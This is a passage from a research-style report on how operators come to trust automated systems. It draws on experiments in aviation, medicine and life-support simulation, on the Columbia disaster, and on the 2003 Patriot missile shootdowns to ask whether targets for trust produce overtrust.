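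In this example, an operator who never checks would soon learn her mistake, because she'd meet a failure about once in 34 operations. If failures were a thousand times rarer and each cost a thousand times as much, the costs in the table would be the same, but she would wait about 34,000 operations for her first failure. False confidence from easy demonstrations should therefore last longest where failures are rare and catastrophic, which is also where it's most dangerous.

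All this assumes that operators take what they see at face value. Chen and colleagues found that people's trust rose when they watched the robot succeed and fell when they watched it fail. When people stepped in, their trust stayed about the same or fell slightly. But they didn't test whether people discount successes chosen for them, and experienced pilots may be good at discounting these. If operators watched a series of easy runs and their estimates for hard conditions didn't change, the demonstrations wouldn't be causing overtrust.

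Overtrust does little damage unless it also changes what people do, such as how often operators check a system's hard cases. In Chen and colleagues' online experiment, with 201 participants, the robot either started with the glass or left it until last, after the bottles and a can of fish. Participants stepped in to take the glass 31% less often when it came last. In a laboratory version with 20 people, they did so 71% less often. This was a good result because the robot never failed in these experiments, but with a clumsier robot it would have meant more broken glasses. The link between trust and behavior was fairly loose, though. A model that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one that left it out.

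### When raising trust helps

The same example also shows why raising trust can be worthwhile. Operators who check everything lose 2.0 per operation. If a program teaches them where the system is reliable, they rightly trust it more, stop checking routine cases and lose 1.1, which is 45% less. If the program instead persuades them that the system is reliable everywhere, they lose 2.9. Yet the second program would probably score higher on a survey of average trust, and it would certainly score higher on the share of operations left unchecked (100% against 90%). A manager with a deadline and only those two measures would choose the wrong program.

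Raising trust helps if it stops operators from checking cases that fail less than 2% of the time, and does harm if it stops them from checking cases that fail more often. Even indiscriminate trust can be better than checking everything. If hard cases made up only 2% of use, for example, never checking would lead to a loss of 1.38, which is lower than the loss from checking every case. A campaign to build confidence could therefore help a unit that flies mostly in good weather and harm one that doesn't, although teaching both units to recognize the hard cases would work better.

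Real checks also miss some failures, which is another reason to skip the pointless ones. If a check caught only two-thirds of failures, checking everything would result in a loss of 2.97, slightly more than never checking, while checking only the hard cases would result in a loss of 1.77.

Some research on robots suggests that seeking trust needn't do much harm. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites and advises its partner whether to put on protective gear. Adding a reward for gaining trust barely affected the mission when the partner's trust started high. When it started low, the reward made the results worse in some cases, mainly when the simulated partner tended to do the opposite of what a distrusted robot advised. But the robot could earn the reward only by giving advice that turned out to be right,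 a restriction that doesn't apply to managers who choose their own demonstrations.

In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people supervised a robot that collected objects and could ask for help. The researchers' estimates suggest that asking for help with difficult tasks can increase people's trust. If that holds for pilots, a program could meet its trust target by having the aircraft flag the cases it handles badly, and the pilots would learn which cases to check.

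### The date for Node 2

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* is a well-documented case of a deadline affecting judgments about safety. At launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the pressure to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA hoped that meeting the date would restore its credibility with the White House and Congress. The deadline was therefore partly meant to earn trust, though from NASA's funders rather than its astronauts.

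By all accounts the date was realistic when NASA approved it in 2001. Delays then accumulated but the date didn't change, until NASA had to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. The station program cut back some of its testing, and workers won praise for each day they saved.

In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket on another shuttle flight. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying this as an "in-flight anomaly," which would have required engineers to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from that spot this way. This time they assigned an "action" instead, and its due date slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was *Columbia*'s last. A long delay to the first of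 those flights would have made NASA miss the date for Node 2.

NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off that area again. Its calculation left out three known losses and ignored flights without usable pictures. The Board later counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%, including *Columbia*'s own and two that NASA had overlooked. When foam hit *Columbia*, managers worried mostly about delays to the next flight and declined to request pictures of the wing in orbit. After a debris strike in 1988, by contrast, mission control had asked the crew of *Atlantis* to inspect the damage with a camera.

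The case resembles the feared effect of a trust target in that managers downgraded a failure, relied on an optimistic estimate and then passed up a check. But the overconfident people were managers, so the case doesn't show that a deadline makes operators overconfident. The date also wasn't the only cause. NASA had been getting used to foam strikes for two decades, and one of its offices had called the damage an "accepted flight risk" in 1992. In its formal finding, the Board said only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including the one about the October strike.

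Cowing (2003) reports in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* that the Board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said every manager denied any schedule pressure, while the workers all reported a lot of it. The Board concluded that the evidence favored the workers. Anyone who wants to know whether a trust deadline is distorting a program should therefore talk to the people who run the tests as well as the managers who set the date.

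## Experiments and field studies on how operators come to trust machines

A deadline for operator trust can cause overtrust only if operators' trust depends on what the program lets them see. Experimenters can test whether it does by controlling which failures people encounter. They first have to decide how to measure trust, as does any program with a trust target.

### Ways of measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. The best known, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 statements about the system. Researchers reverse the scores on the first five, which express distrust, and average all 12. This average can barely change even when systems differ greatly in quality. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of decisions about hazardous weather in aviation, the average score was 4.02 for the baseline version of a warning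 tool, 4.57 for a more accurate one and 4.58 for one more accurate still. A program targeting this score would have had little reason to pay for the last improvement.

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2022), Army researchers Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 professional drone operators a simulated target finder that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The less accurate version raised three times as many false alarms, yet questionnaires showed no reliable difference in trust between the groups. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. An operational test may not have many more operators, so a steady trust score wouldn't be good evidence that a software update had done no harm.

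Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote a shorter questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), for use in operational tests. It has nine statements, some about whether users understand the system and the rest about how well it performs. The split is useful because a pilot who rates the system's performance highly but doesn't know its limits is likely to overtrust it. Mezzacappa and colleagues created a separate survey for weapons that use AI, as part of research with more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, mock battles and simulations.

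A questionnaire at the end of a mission measures trust over the whole mission, so it doesn't show how trust changed along the way. Researchers can instead have operators rate their trust every minute or so, but this interrupts them. Eye tracking doesn't interrupt operators, and it's harder to fake than a survey answer. However, pilots are likely to look at an autopilot less both when they trust it and when they are too busy, so looking less doesn't necessarily indicate trust.

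Reliance is easier to observe, since a computer can log each time someone accepts, checks or overrides advice. Deciding how much reliance is right is harder. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands worked out the right amount for a device that helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. Bryant (2009) summarized their project for the Canadian military in *Combat Identification (15au)*. A laser on the soldier's rifle queries the target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If there is no answer, the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder isn't working.

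They used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from how readily they call something an enemy (response bias). Suppose, to simplify, that half of all targets are enemies, half are friends, and the two possible mistakes are equally costly. A soldier should then shoot at a silent target if what he sees is more than $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from an enemy as from a friend, where

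$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{friend} \mid \text{no answer})}{P(\text{enemy} \mid \text{no answer})}.$$

If a quarter of friendly transponders fail, 80% of silent targets are enemies and $\beta^*$ is 0.25. If half fail, only 67% are enemies and $\beta^*$ is 0.5, so the soldier should require visual evidence twice as strong before shooting. A soldier who still uses 0.25 is relying too heavily on the device. (In practice, shooting a friend is usually the worse mistake, which raises both thresholds.) The same behavior can be right with one device and reckless with another, so judging it requires knowing how often the transponders fail.

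This applies to every measure of trust. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation on fighter pilots, borrows a definition that makes the point explicit. Let $P_{\text{auto}}$ be the chance that the machine succeeds at a task, $P_{\text{man}}$ the chance that the pilot succeeds without it, and $P_{\text{trust}}$ the pilot's estimate of the machine's chance. Then

$$\text{overtrust: } P_{\text{trust}} > P_{\text{man}} > P_{\text{auto}} \qquad \text{undertrust: } P_{\text{trust}} < P_{\text{man}} < P_{\text{auto}}.$$

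Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights herself and the software would win 50%. If she thinks the software would win 70%, she overtrusts it. If she thinks it would win 55%, she still overestimates it but correctly chooses to fly herself, so the definition doesn't count this as overtrust. A trust survey estimates only $P_{\text{trust}}$, so a rise from 55% to 70% would look like progress, even though it would lead her to hand control to software that wins less often than she does.

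### Trust in the cockpit

Taylor works at SoarTech, the contractor that measured pilots' trust for Air Combat Evolution. He proposed measuring all the quantities continuously during a dogfight. The pilot's heart rate, skin response and eye movements would indicate her trust, as would how often she took over the controls and how much attention she gave to her other jobs. An independent assessor would estimate the software's chance of winning from its record in similar situations. The helmet display would then show, for example, a 75% chance of winning in the next 30 seconds.

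Pilots who tried an early version in virtual reality found it useful to have an indicator of whether they were on the offensive or the defensive. The estimate of winning was hard to compute and would help only if it was reliable. Without a reliable estimate, the display can raise or lower trust but can't calibrate it. Taylor also noted that the display must sometimes lead pilots to trust the software less, which he called counterintuitive.

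Air Combat Evolution also helped fund research in real aircraft. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, recorded participants' gaze, head position, workload and trust during live combat maneuvers, while simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. An aid that helped participants divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks improved task performance, reduced workload and increased trust. The performance result is encouraging, but the increase in trust is harder to interpret because an attention aid doesn't improve how the autonomy flies.

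Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested a setup similar to the Air Force's plans for Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Their employer, the simulator company CAE, paid for the study. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with almost no flying experience each used an F-16 simulator to command four uncrewed aircraft against air defenses. The aircraft combined their sensor data into a confidence score for whether each of five targets was real or a decoy. Participants could check the score against data from individual aircraft, and after each decision they learned whether the target was real. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a tablet that blinked if they went 45 seconds without answering.

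Participants trusted good advice more than bad, with average ratings of 3.82 and 2.37. The accuracy of the first few recommendations seemed to set trust for the whole mission. When the advice started badly and then improved, average trust wasn't significantly higher than when it was bad throughout. This finding needs replication before anyone plans around it, because an average over a mission can hide a change near its end, and the paper's text and its table of conditions give different orders of good and bad advice for two of the four missions. If it holds up, managers could raise trust by putting the easy cases first.

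The running ratings didn't significantly predict how well participants identified targets. A questionnaire after each mission predicted both their accuracy (a correlation of 0.41) and how often they followed the advice (0.48). However, these correlations pool missions with good and bad advice, and good advice would raise both trust and accuracy even if trust itself had no effect. Heart rate was even less useful, because the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the wireless signal and the statistically significant difference in pilots' heart rates between the moments around feedback and the rest of the mission was less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

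### Is trust the right thing to measure?

Some researchers would stop measuring trust. *Why the Trust in Autonomy Paradigm Should be Abandonned*, an essay by a former Army researcher, accepts that trust exists but calls its level at any moment irrelevant to how well the person and machine perform together. People may over-rely on a machine they claim to distrust, or claim to trust one fully and then leave it off. The author would rather predict and influence people's decisions directly. In an Army driving experiment, a visual signal showed participants when switching the automated driver on or off would be the better choice, and they performed better with less effort when they followed it.

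The research on the combat identification device partly supports this view. In one experiment, changing how the device was activated and how it displayed its answer affected people's trust in it but generally not their reliance on it. A program could therefore improve a trust score by redesigning the display without changing decisions about whom to shoot. In another experiment, however, people who trusted the device more did rely on it more, and their trust tracked their beliefs about its reliability, which were often wrong.

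Trust seems worth measuring as a clue to what people believe, but it's a poor final test of whether they use a machine well. An organization that wants operators to make good decisions can measure those decisions, provided it includes hard cases and knows the right answers.

### What successes and failures teach

In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants went through a simulated four-week jungle trip while a robot fed their pet. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average trust was 5.0 at the start, 7.2 after one week, 7.5 after two and 7.8 after three. Then the robot malfunctioned and trust fell to 3.4. Most of the rise came in the first week, so a program with a deadline might not need a long record of success to get a high trust score.

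*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes three regularities in earlier research: failures usually change trust more than successes do, trust at one moment depends heavily on trust just before it, and trust stabilizes as people get used to a system. How long a failure affects trust varies a lot. In a driving experiment, *How Can I Trust You?*, trust fell after the automation failed but was already rising again ten seconds after a second failure. Survey results can therefore depend on how soon after a failure people take the survey.

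Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied how an aid's failures affect operators' behavior as well as their trust. Eighty-eight engineering students supervised a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. When a valve stuck or a sensor broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault and offered to carry out the repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Everyone then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

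Having seen the aid fail protected people from following its final wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 people who had seen a failure, 2 followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Contrary to what Manzey and colleagues expected, the number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. Even a short run without a failure left people exposed, with 6 of 22 making the mistake after 5 correct diagnoses and 3 of 22 after 20.

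Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, the early failure also lowered trust, which took about 20 successes to recover. Until the final failure, this group's ratings stayed below those of people who had seen only successes. But the group with less trust used the aid better, opening 97.4% of the readings needed to check its correct diagnoses, against 92.0% for the others, and they kept checking even as their trust recovered. At almost any point in those two hours, the people whose training had left them worse prepared would have scored higher on a trust survey.

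This is the closest laboratory evidence for the worry about trust targets. It shows that a sheltered introduction can produce both higher trust and more mistakes, but not that managers with a deadline would choose such an introduction. The participants were also students in sessions of up to two hours, whereas pilots may spend years with a system and hear about its failures from colleagues.

The experiment also shows that people can look at information without taking it in, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing," so tracking where people look can overstate their vigilance. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had seen, including three who remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it was much too low.

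To avoid influencing the trust ratings, the researchers also hid the question about the aid in a list of 18 so that participants wouldn't guess which answer mattered. A program that has announced a trust target can't hide from its operators which answer matters.

### Warnings are not enough

Warning people that a system can fail may not be enough if they have only seen it work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 participants and an earlier version of the life-support simulation. They warned everyone that the aid could fail, but only some participants encountered wrong diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it, as about a fifth of all participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

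*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, also reports a companion experiment with another 24 students, this time using an aid that sometimes failed to raise an alarm. All participants again heard that the aid might fail, and half of them experienced two missed alarms among ten faults in training. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of those who had only been warned overlooked it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. By the second missed alarm the difference had almost disappeared (22% against 18%), presumably because everyone had now experienced one.

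But the training didn't help with wrong diagnoses. When the aid gave one at the end, 74% of participants followed it, and the share was about the same in each group. In the 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more but didn't make them watch more closely for missed alarms. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reported that simple practice doesn't cure complacency. These results suggest the reason is that practice helps when it includes failures, and mainly against the kind of failure that people practiced.

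To calibrate operators' trust well, a program would therefore have to show them each important way the system fails. For an uncrewed jet, that might include losing its data link, misidentifying a target and failing to follow an order. Each exercise would take time and would probably lower trust for a while.

### Fielding a system too early

Releasing a system before it works well can also cause lasting undertrust. In a 2024 study, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had 98 people judge whether a flashed image contained more blue or more orange squares, with help from an automated recommendation. The task was hard because the colors were split 51 to 49. Over 300 trials, the recommendations improved from 50% to 100% correct for one group and worsened from 100% to 50% for the other.

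People whose aid became less reliable began with high trust and lowered it after a delay, which was reasonable. But people whose aid became more reliable also trusted it less and less, even while its advice was perfect. In a follow-up experiment, 49 people started with an aid that was right 70% of the time. Their trust rose as the aid improved and leveled off once it was perfect.

Participants in these experiments never learned whether an answer was right, so they had little chance to notice that the aid had improved. Real operators usually get some feedback, so their trust might recover better. The comparison between starting points is also fairly weak because Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the 70% group separately rather than assigning people at random. Still, the results give a program manager a self-interested reason to delay, because starting too soon could cause the program to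 miss its trust target.

The experiments also found that people whose aid improved gave more correct answers as it got better, although they reported trusting it less. They were probably using its advice at least some of the time. A manager who saw only the trust ratings would have thought the project was failing when it was starting to work.

### Telling operators how reliable a machine is

Telling people how well the machine performs is a more direct way to calibrate trust. Bryant reports that participants had trouble estimating the combat identification device's reliability from experience, but that telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance. People also distinguished friends from enemies better when a symbol on the display dimmed and degraded as reliability fell, and they relied on the device more appropriately when a single display showed both the identification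 and its reliability.

Operators can't tell from an aid's overall reliability which cases are risky. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft and advise on handling it. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

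This is better evidence than a higher trust score would have been, because McGuirl and Sarter measured both what the pilots believed and what happened to the aircraft. The pilots were also experienced professionals. But displaying a machine's confidence helps only if that confidence is lower when the machine is more likely to be wrong, and even then it may not help. In another experiment, advice labeled "somewhat" or "highly" confident produced no better results overall than unlabeled advice, although people seemed to rely less on the less confident advice.

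Operators who command several machines also have to remember which one is unreliable. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, a report for the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labeled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time while the other three were always right. The students could look at a photograph before accepting a label. Those who had to work out the drones' accuracy themselves trusted all four about equally and checked their labels about equally often.

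Other participants learned each drone's accuracy in advance and got feedback after every answer. They rated the faulty drone lower than the rest, but their performance was only slightly better. The four drones had the same design, which may have encouraged the students to treat them as one system. In the life-support experiments, by contrast, people readily distinguished between an aid's alarms and its diagnoses. When pilots are reported to trust their drones, a squadron commander should probably ask which drones they mean.

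### Experts and bad advice

Professional training doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter and Schroeder's *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches, some with an aid and some without. Accurate advice improved their flying, but with inaccurate advice they did worse than pilots who had no aid, even though they could have felt from the aircraft's motion that the advice was wrong. The loss was especially large when the aid gave instructions rather than only reporting where the ice was.

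Dratsch and colleagues found the same weakness in radiologists in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers rated about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong.

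These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. Wrong suggestions were also much more common than they would be with a good commercial product. Still, the experiment shows that specialists can follow bad advice on images they are trained to read. Every radiologist saw the opening run of correct suggestions, so its contribution to this effect, if any, is unknown.

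In 2025 Qazi and colleagues reported a randomized trial with a language model. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult the model's recommendations. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for physicians whose recommendations contained no such errors. The course had included lessons on evaluating AI output critically, but these evidently weren't enough to keep the errors from lowering scores.

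Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, so the average harm should be smaller, but physicians also get less practice catching the mistakes that remain. The life-support experiments suggest that physicians would benefit from seeing some wrong recommendations in training, where no patient is at risk, though neither clinical experiment tested this.

### A system that earned pilots' trust

US Air Force pilots came to trust the automatic ground collision avoidance system largely because it was reliable. The system compares an F-16's path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force began installing it across its newer F-16s in 2014 and by the early 2020s credited it with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, for example, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out during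 a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive.

Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose. A system that took the controls whenever they did so would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger, and pilots would have good reason to switch it off. The designers therefore ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. The system waits until the last moment, when a pilot who was aware of the ground would almost certainly have pulled up already. This leaves less margin for error, but when the system does act, the pilot usually needs it.

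Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues studied the test pilots' trust in the system and reported in 2016 that one of the main reasons for it was the lack of nuisance activations. The pilots also liked that the system recovered the aircraft much as they would have themselves, and that training let them see and verify its reliability. The system's reputation also mattered, as did communication among the organizations that developed it.

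In 2017 Ho and colleagues reported on interviews with F-16 pilots during the system's first year in service. The researchers judged that most of the pilots trusted it appropriately. The pilots kept a healthy skepticism, and news of lives saved increased their trust. From the interviews, the researchers also thought that one display cue might have the side effect of changing how pilots fly. Markers on the display move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches, and a pilot could, for instance, use them to judge how low he can safely go, which is not their purpose.

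This is strong evidence that a military organization can win trust by first making a system trustworthy. It is weaker evidence about calibration, because interviews can't establish whether pilots' trust matches the system's performance in each condition, such as flight over poorly mapped terrain. The case is also easier than most. The pilot doesn't have to supervise the system or decide when to accept its advice, and can benefit from it even while unconscious. A pilot commanding an uncrewed wingman has to exercise much more judgment. The Air Force also couldn't have scheduled pilots' trust for a particular date, because much of it followed real saves.

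### The missing experiment

None of these researchers gave anyone a deadline or a reward for raising other people's trust. They chose what participants would see, so their experiments show how people respond to a flattering or an honest introduction, but not which one a manager under pressure would provide. The simulations by Chen and colleagues and by Guo, Shi and Yang came closest to including such a reward, but it went to a robot instead of a manager.

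The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could recruit instructors to introduce trainees to an imperfect decision aid, using practice cases that the instructors choose from a library of easy and hard ones. They would pay some instructors according to how much the trainees trusted the aid on a fixed date, others according to how well the trainees used it on new cases, and the rest a flat fee. To separate the effect of the deadline from that of the reward, half of each group would have no fixed date.

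If instructors paid for trust chose easier cases, and their trainees then missed more of the aid's failures, that would be direct evidence for each step from incentive to overtrust. If they chose much the same cases as other instructors, there would be much less reason to worry about trust targets, at least for instructors who face the trainees in person. It would also be worth including some trainees who know how their instructor is paid, because they might discount a flawless demonstration.

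## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at hostile ones. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army gave its Patriot crews about as sheltered an introduction to the system as the life-support experiments gave the students who only saw their aid succeed. During the invasion, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

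### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

Patriot's computer classifies each object on the radar by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers a coded radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats, but an operator must authorize any launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where objects are easier to misidentify. Hawley calls its software "brittle" in these conditions, meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous cases badly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance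 was not to use the automatic mode. The mode became attractive once Patriot took on ballistic missile defense, because the missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an engagement.

### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) system and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard. This account comes from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). US investigators concluded that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement when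 they fired, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The British board of inquiry listed training among the contributing factors. It found that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system," and that this crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraq's weapons or spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A more suspicious crew might have saved the aircraft by waiting, but the delay could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

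How much the crew could have done depends on how long they had. Hawley (2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's human factors work on the system. The British figure is probably better, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements, while Hawley mentions his figure only in passing. In a minute, a crew could at least have asked a neighboring battery what it saw.

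### The F-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders evidently trusted the computer less. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone had taken a second look.

The F-18 was shot down despite this precaution. In Hawley's reconstruction, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed in on the F-18.

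An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The official findings on the F-18 took more than 20 months to come out, Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that two batteries had misidentified the jet and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The public summary didn't specify which procedures. If the violations contributed to the shootdown, the Army's training explains less of the loss of the F-18 than Hawley suggests.

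The F-18 shootdown is also weaker evidence of overtrust than the Tornado shootdown. Standby was meant to guard against the computer's mistakes, and it failed because the tactical director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would follow. A director who distrusted the computer could have misunderstood the controls in the same way.

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission first, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. In less than two weeks, the US military had gone from relying on Patriot too much to hardly being able to use it. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

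### Two of 11 engagements

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) against allied aircraft. With so few engagements, the long-run share against allied aircraft could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to about 50%.

When crews fired at what the computer classified as a ballistic missile, the classification was correct in nine of ten cases. The only time they fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile, the target was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but the two classifications may have very different error rates, which the overall rate of 18% would not show.

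The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine ballistic missiles with the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew in the same 30 days. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a tiny chance of misidentifying each one could lead to a shootdown. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how likely it is that the object on the screen is a missile, which depends on how many missiles the enemy is firing. The low loss rate of two in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, does not measure that likelihood.

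If Iraq had fired 200 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, allied aircraft would have been only 1% of its targets. The Board similarly said that Patriot's approach, a largely automatic system with operators "trained to trust the system's software," would be needed in a heavy missile attack but suited this war poorly. The trust the Army taught may have been about right for the war Patriot's designers had in mind.

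### How the Army taught trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

Hawley found that Patriot's culture before the war emphasized "trusting the system without question." Crews practiced what the Army's board called "rote drills," and the Army judged them by how well they followed set procedures. Training focused mostly on certifying crews to join their unit's rotation and less on whether they could handle a confusing situation. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

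The British board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley's team all concluded that the Army had taught crews to trust the system. The three groups weren't fully independent, since the British and American investigators shared evidence and the Army briefed the Defense Science Board. Hawley also quotes from classified inquiry reports, so outsiders can't check the context. The groups' agreement is still persuasive because they had different purposes. The British board was explaining the deaths of British airmen, while the Defense Science Board was mainly assessing lessons for Patriot and its planned successor.

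None of them measured how much the crews trusted Patriot. They inferred overtrust from the crews' training and actions. None described a deadline for crews to trust the system or a reward for raising trust. The closest thing to a target was certification, which required crews to carry out procedures but did not require them to trust the computer.

The shootdowns therefore support one part of the case against trust targets. An institution can instill too much trust by telling people to trust a machine without teaching them how it fails, and people can die as a result. The shootdowns don't show that a deadline leads institutions to do this. The Army did it without a known deadline, apparently because it believed in the system.

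### From success to complacency

Much of that belief came from the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot units used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, Hawley writes, and its confidence turned into complacency. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Patriot's success against the Scuds was disputed. Hawley takes no side but cites work by Theodore Postol that found high miss rates. The Army may have generalized from a success that was smaller than it thought and that came against a different kind of target from the aircraft it later shot down.

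In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the human problems of automated air defense. He also urged the developers of Patriot and its training to be careful with the automatic mode, without success. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist from the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The 1992 version was unpublished. The published version, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, cites later research and discusses the 2003 war, so readers can't tell from it how specific the original warning was.

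The operational tests are better evidence that the Army could have known. According to Hawley, a series of them showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software updates didn't fully fix the problem, and operators' training and procedures never covered it. Officials tended to dismiss human errors in tests as training problems to fix later, and then mostly didn't fix them. Nobody tested their assumption that operators would catch the computer's mistakes.

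Meanwhile, the Army cut training and put less experienced people on its crews. By 2002 its official guidance made automatic engagement the default, the reverse of its original policy. The test results could fail to reach crews without anyone hiding them, because no one had the job of passing them on.

### Other causes

The Tornado would probably have survived if any of several other things had gone right. Its IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply, and gave the crew no warning of it. The British board concluded that an answer from the encrypted IFF would have prevented the shootdown. The battery also lacked the codes to use a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad,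 because they covered weapons worldwide instead of just those Iraq was known to have.

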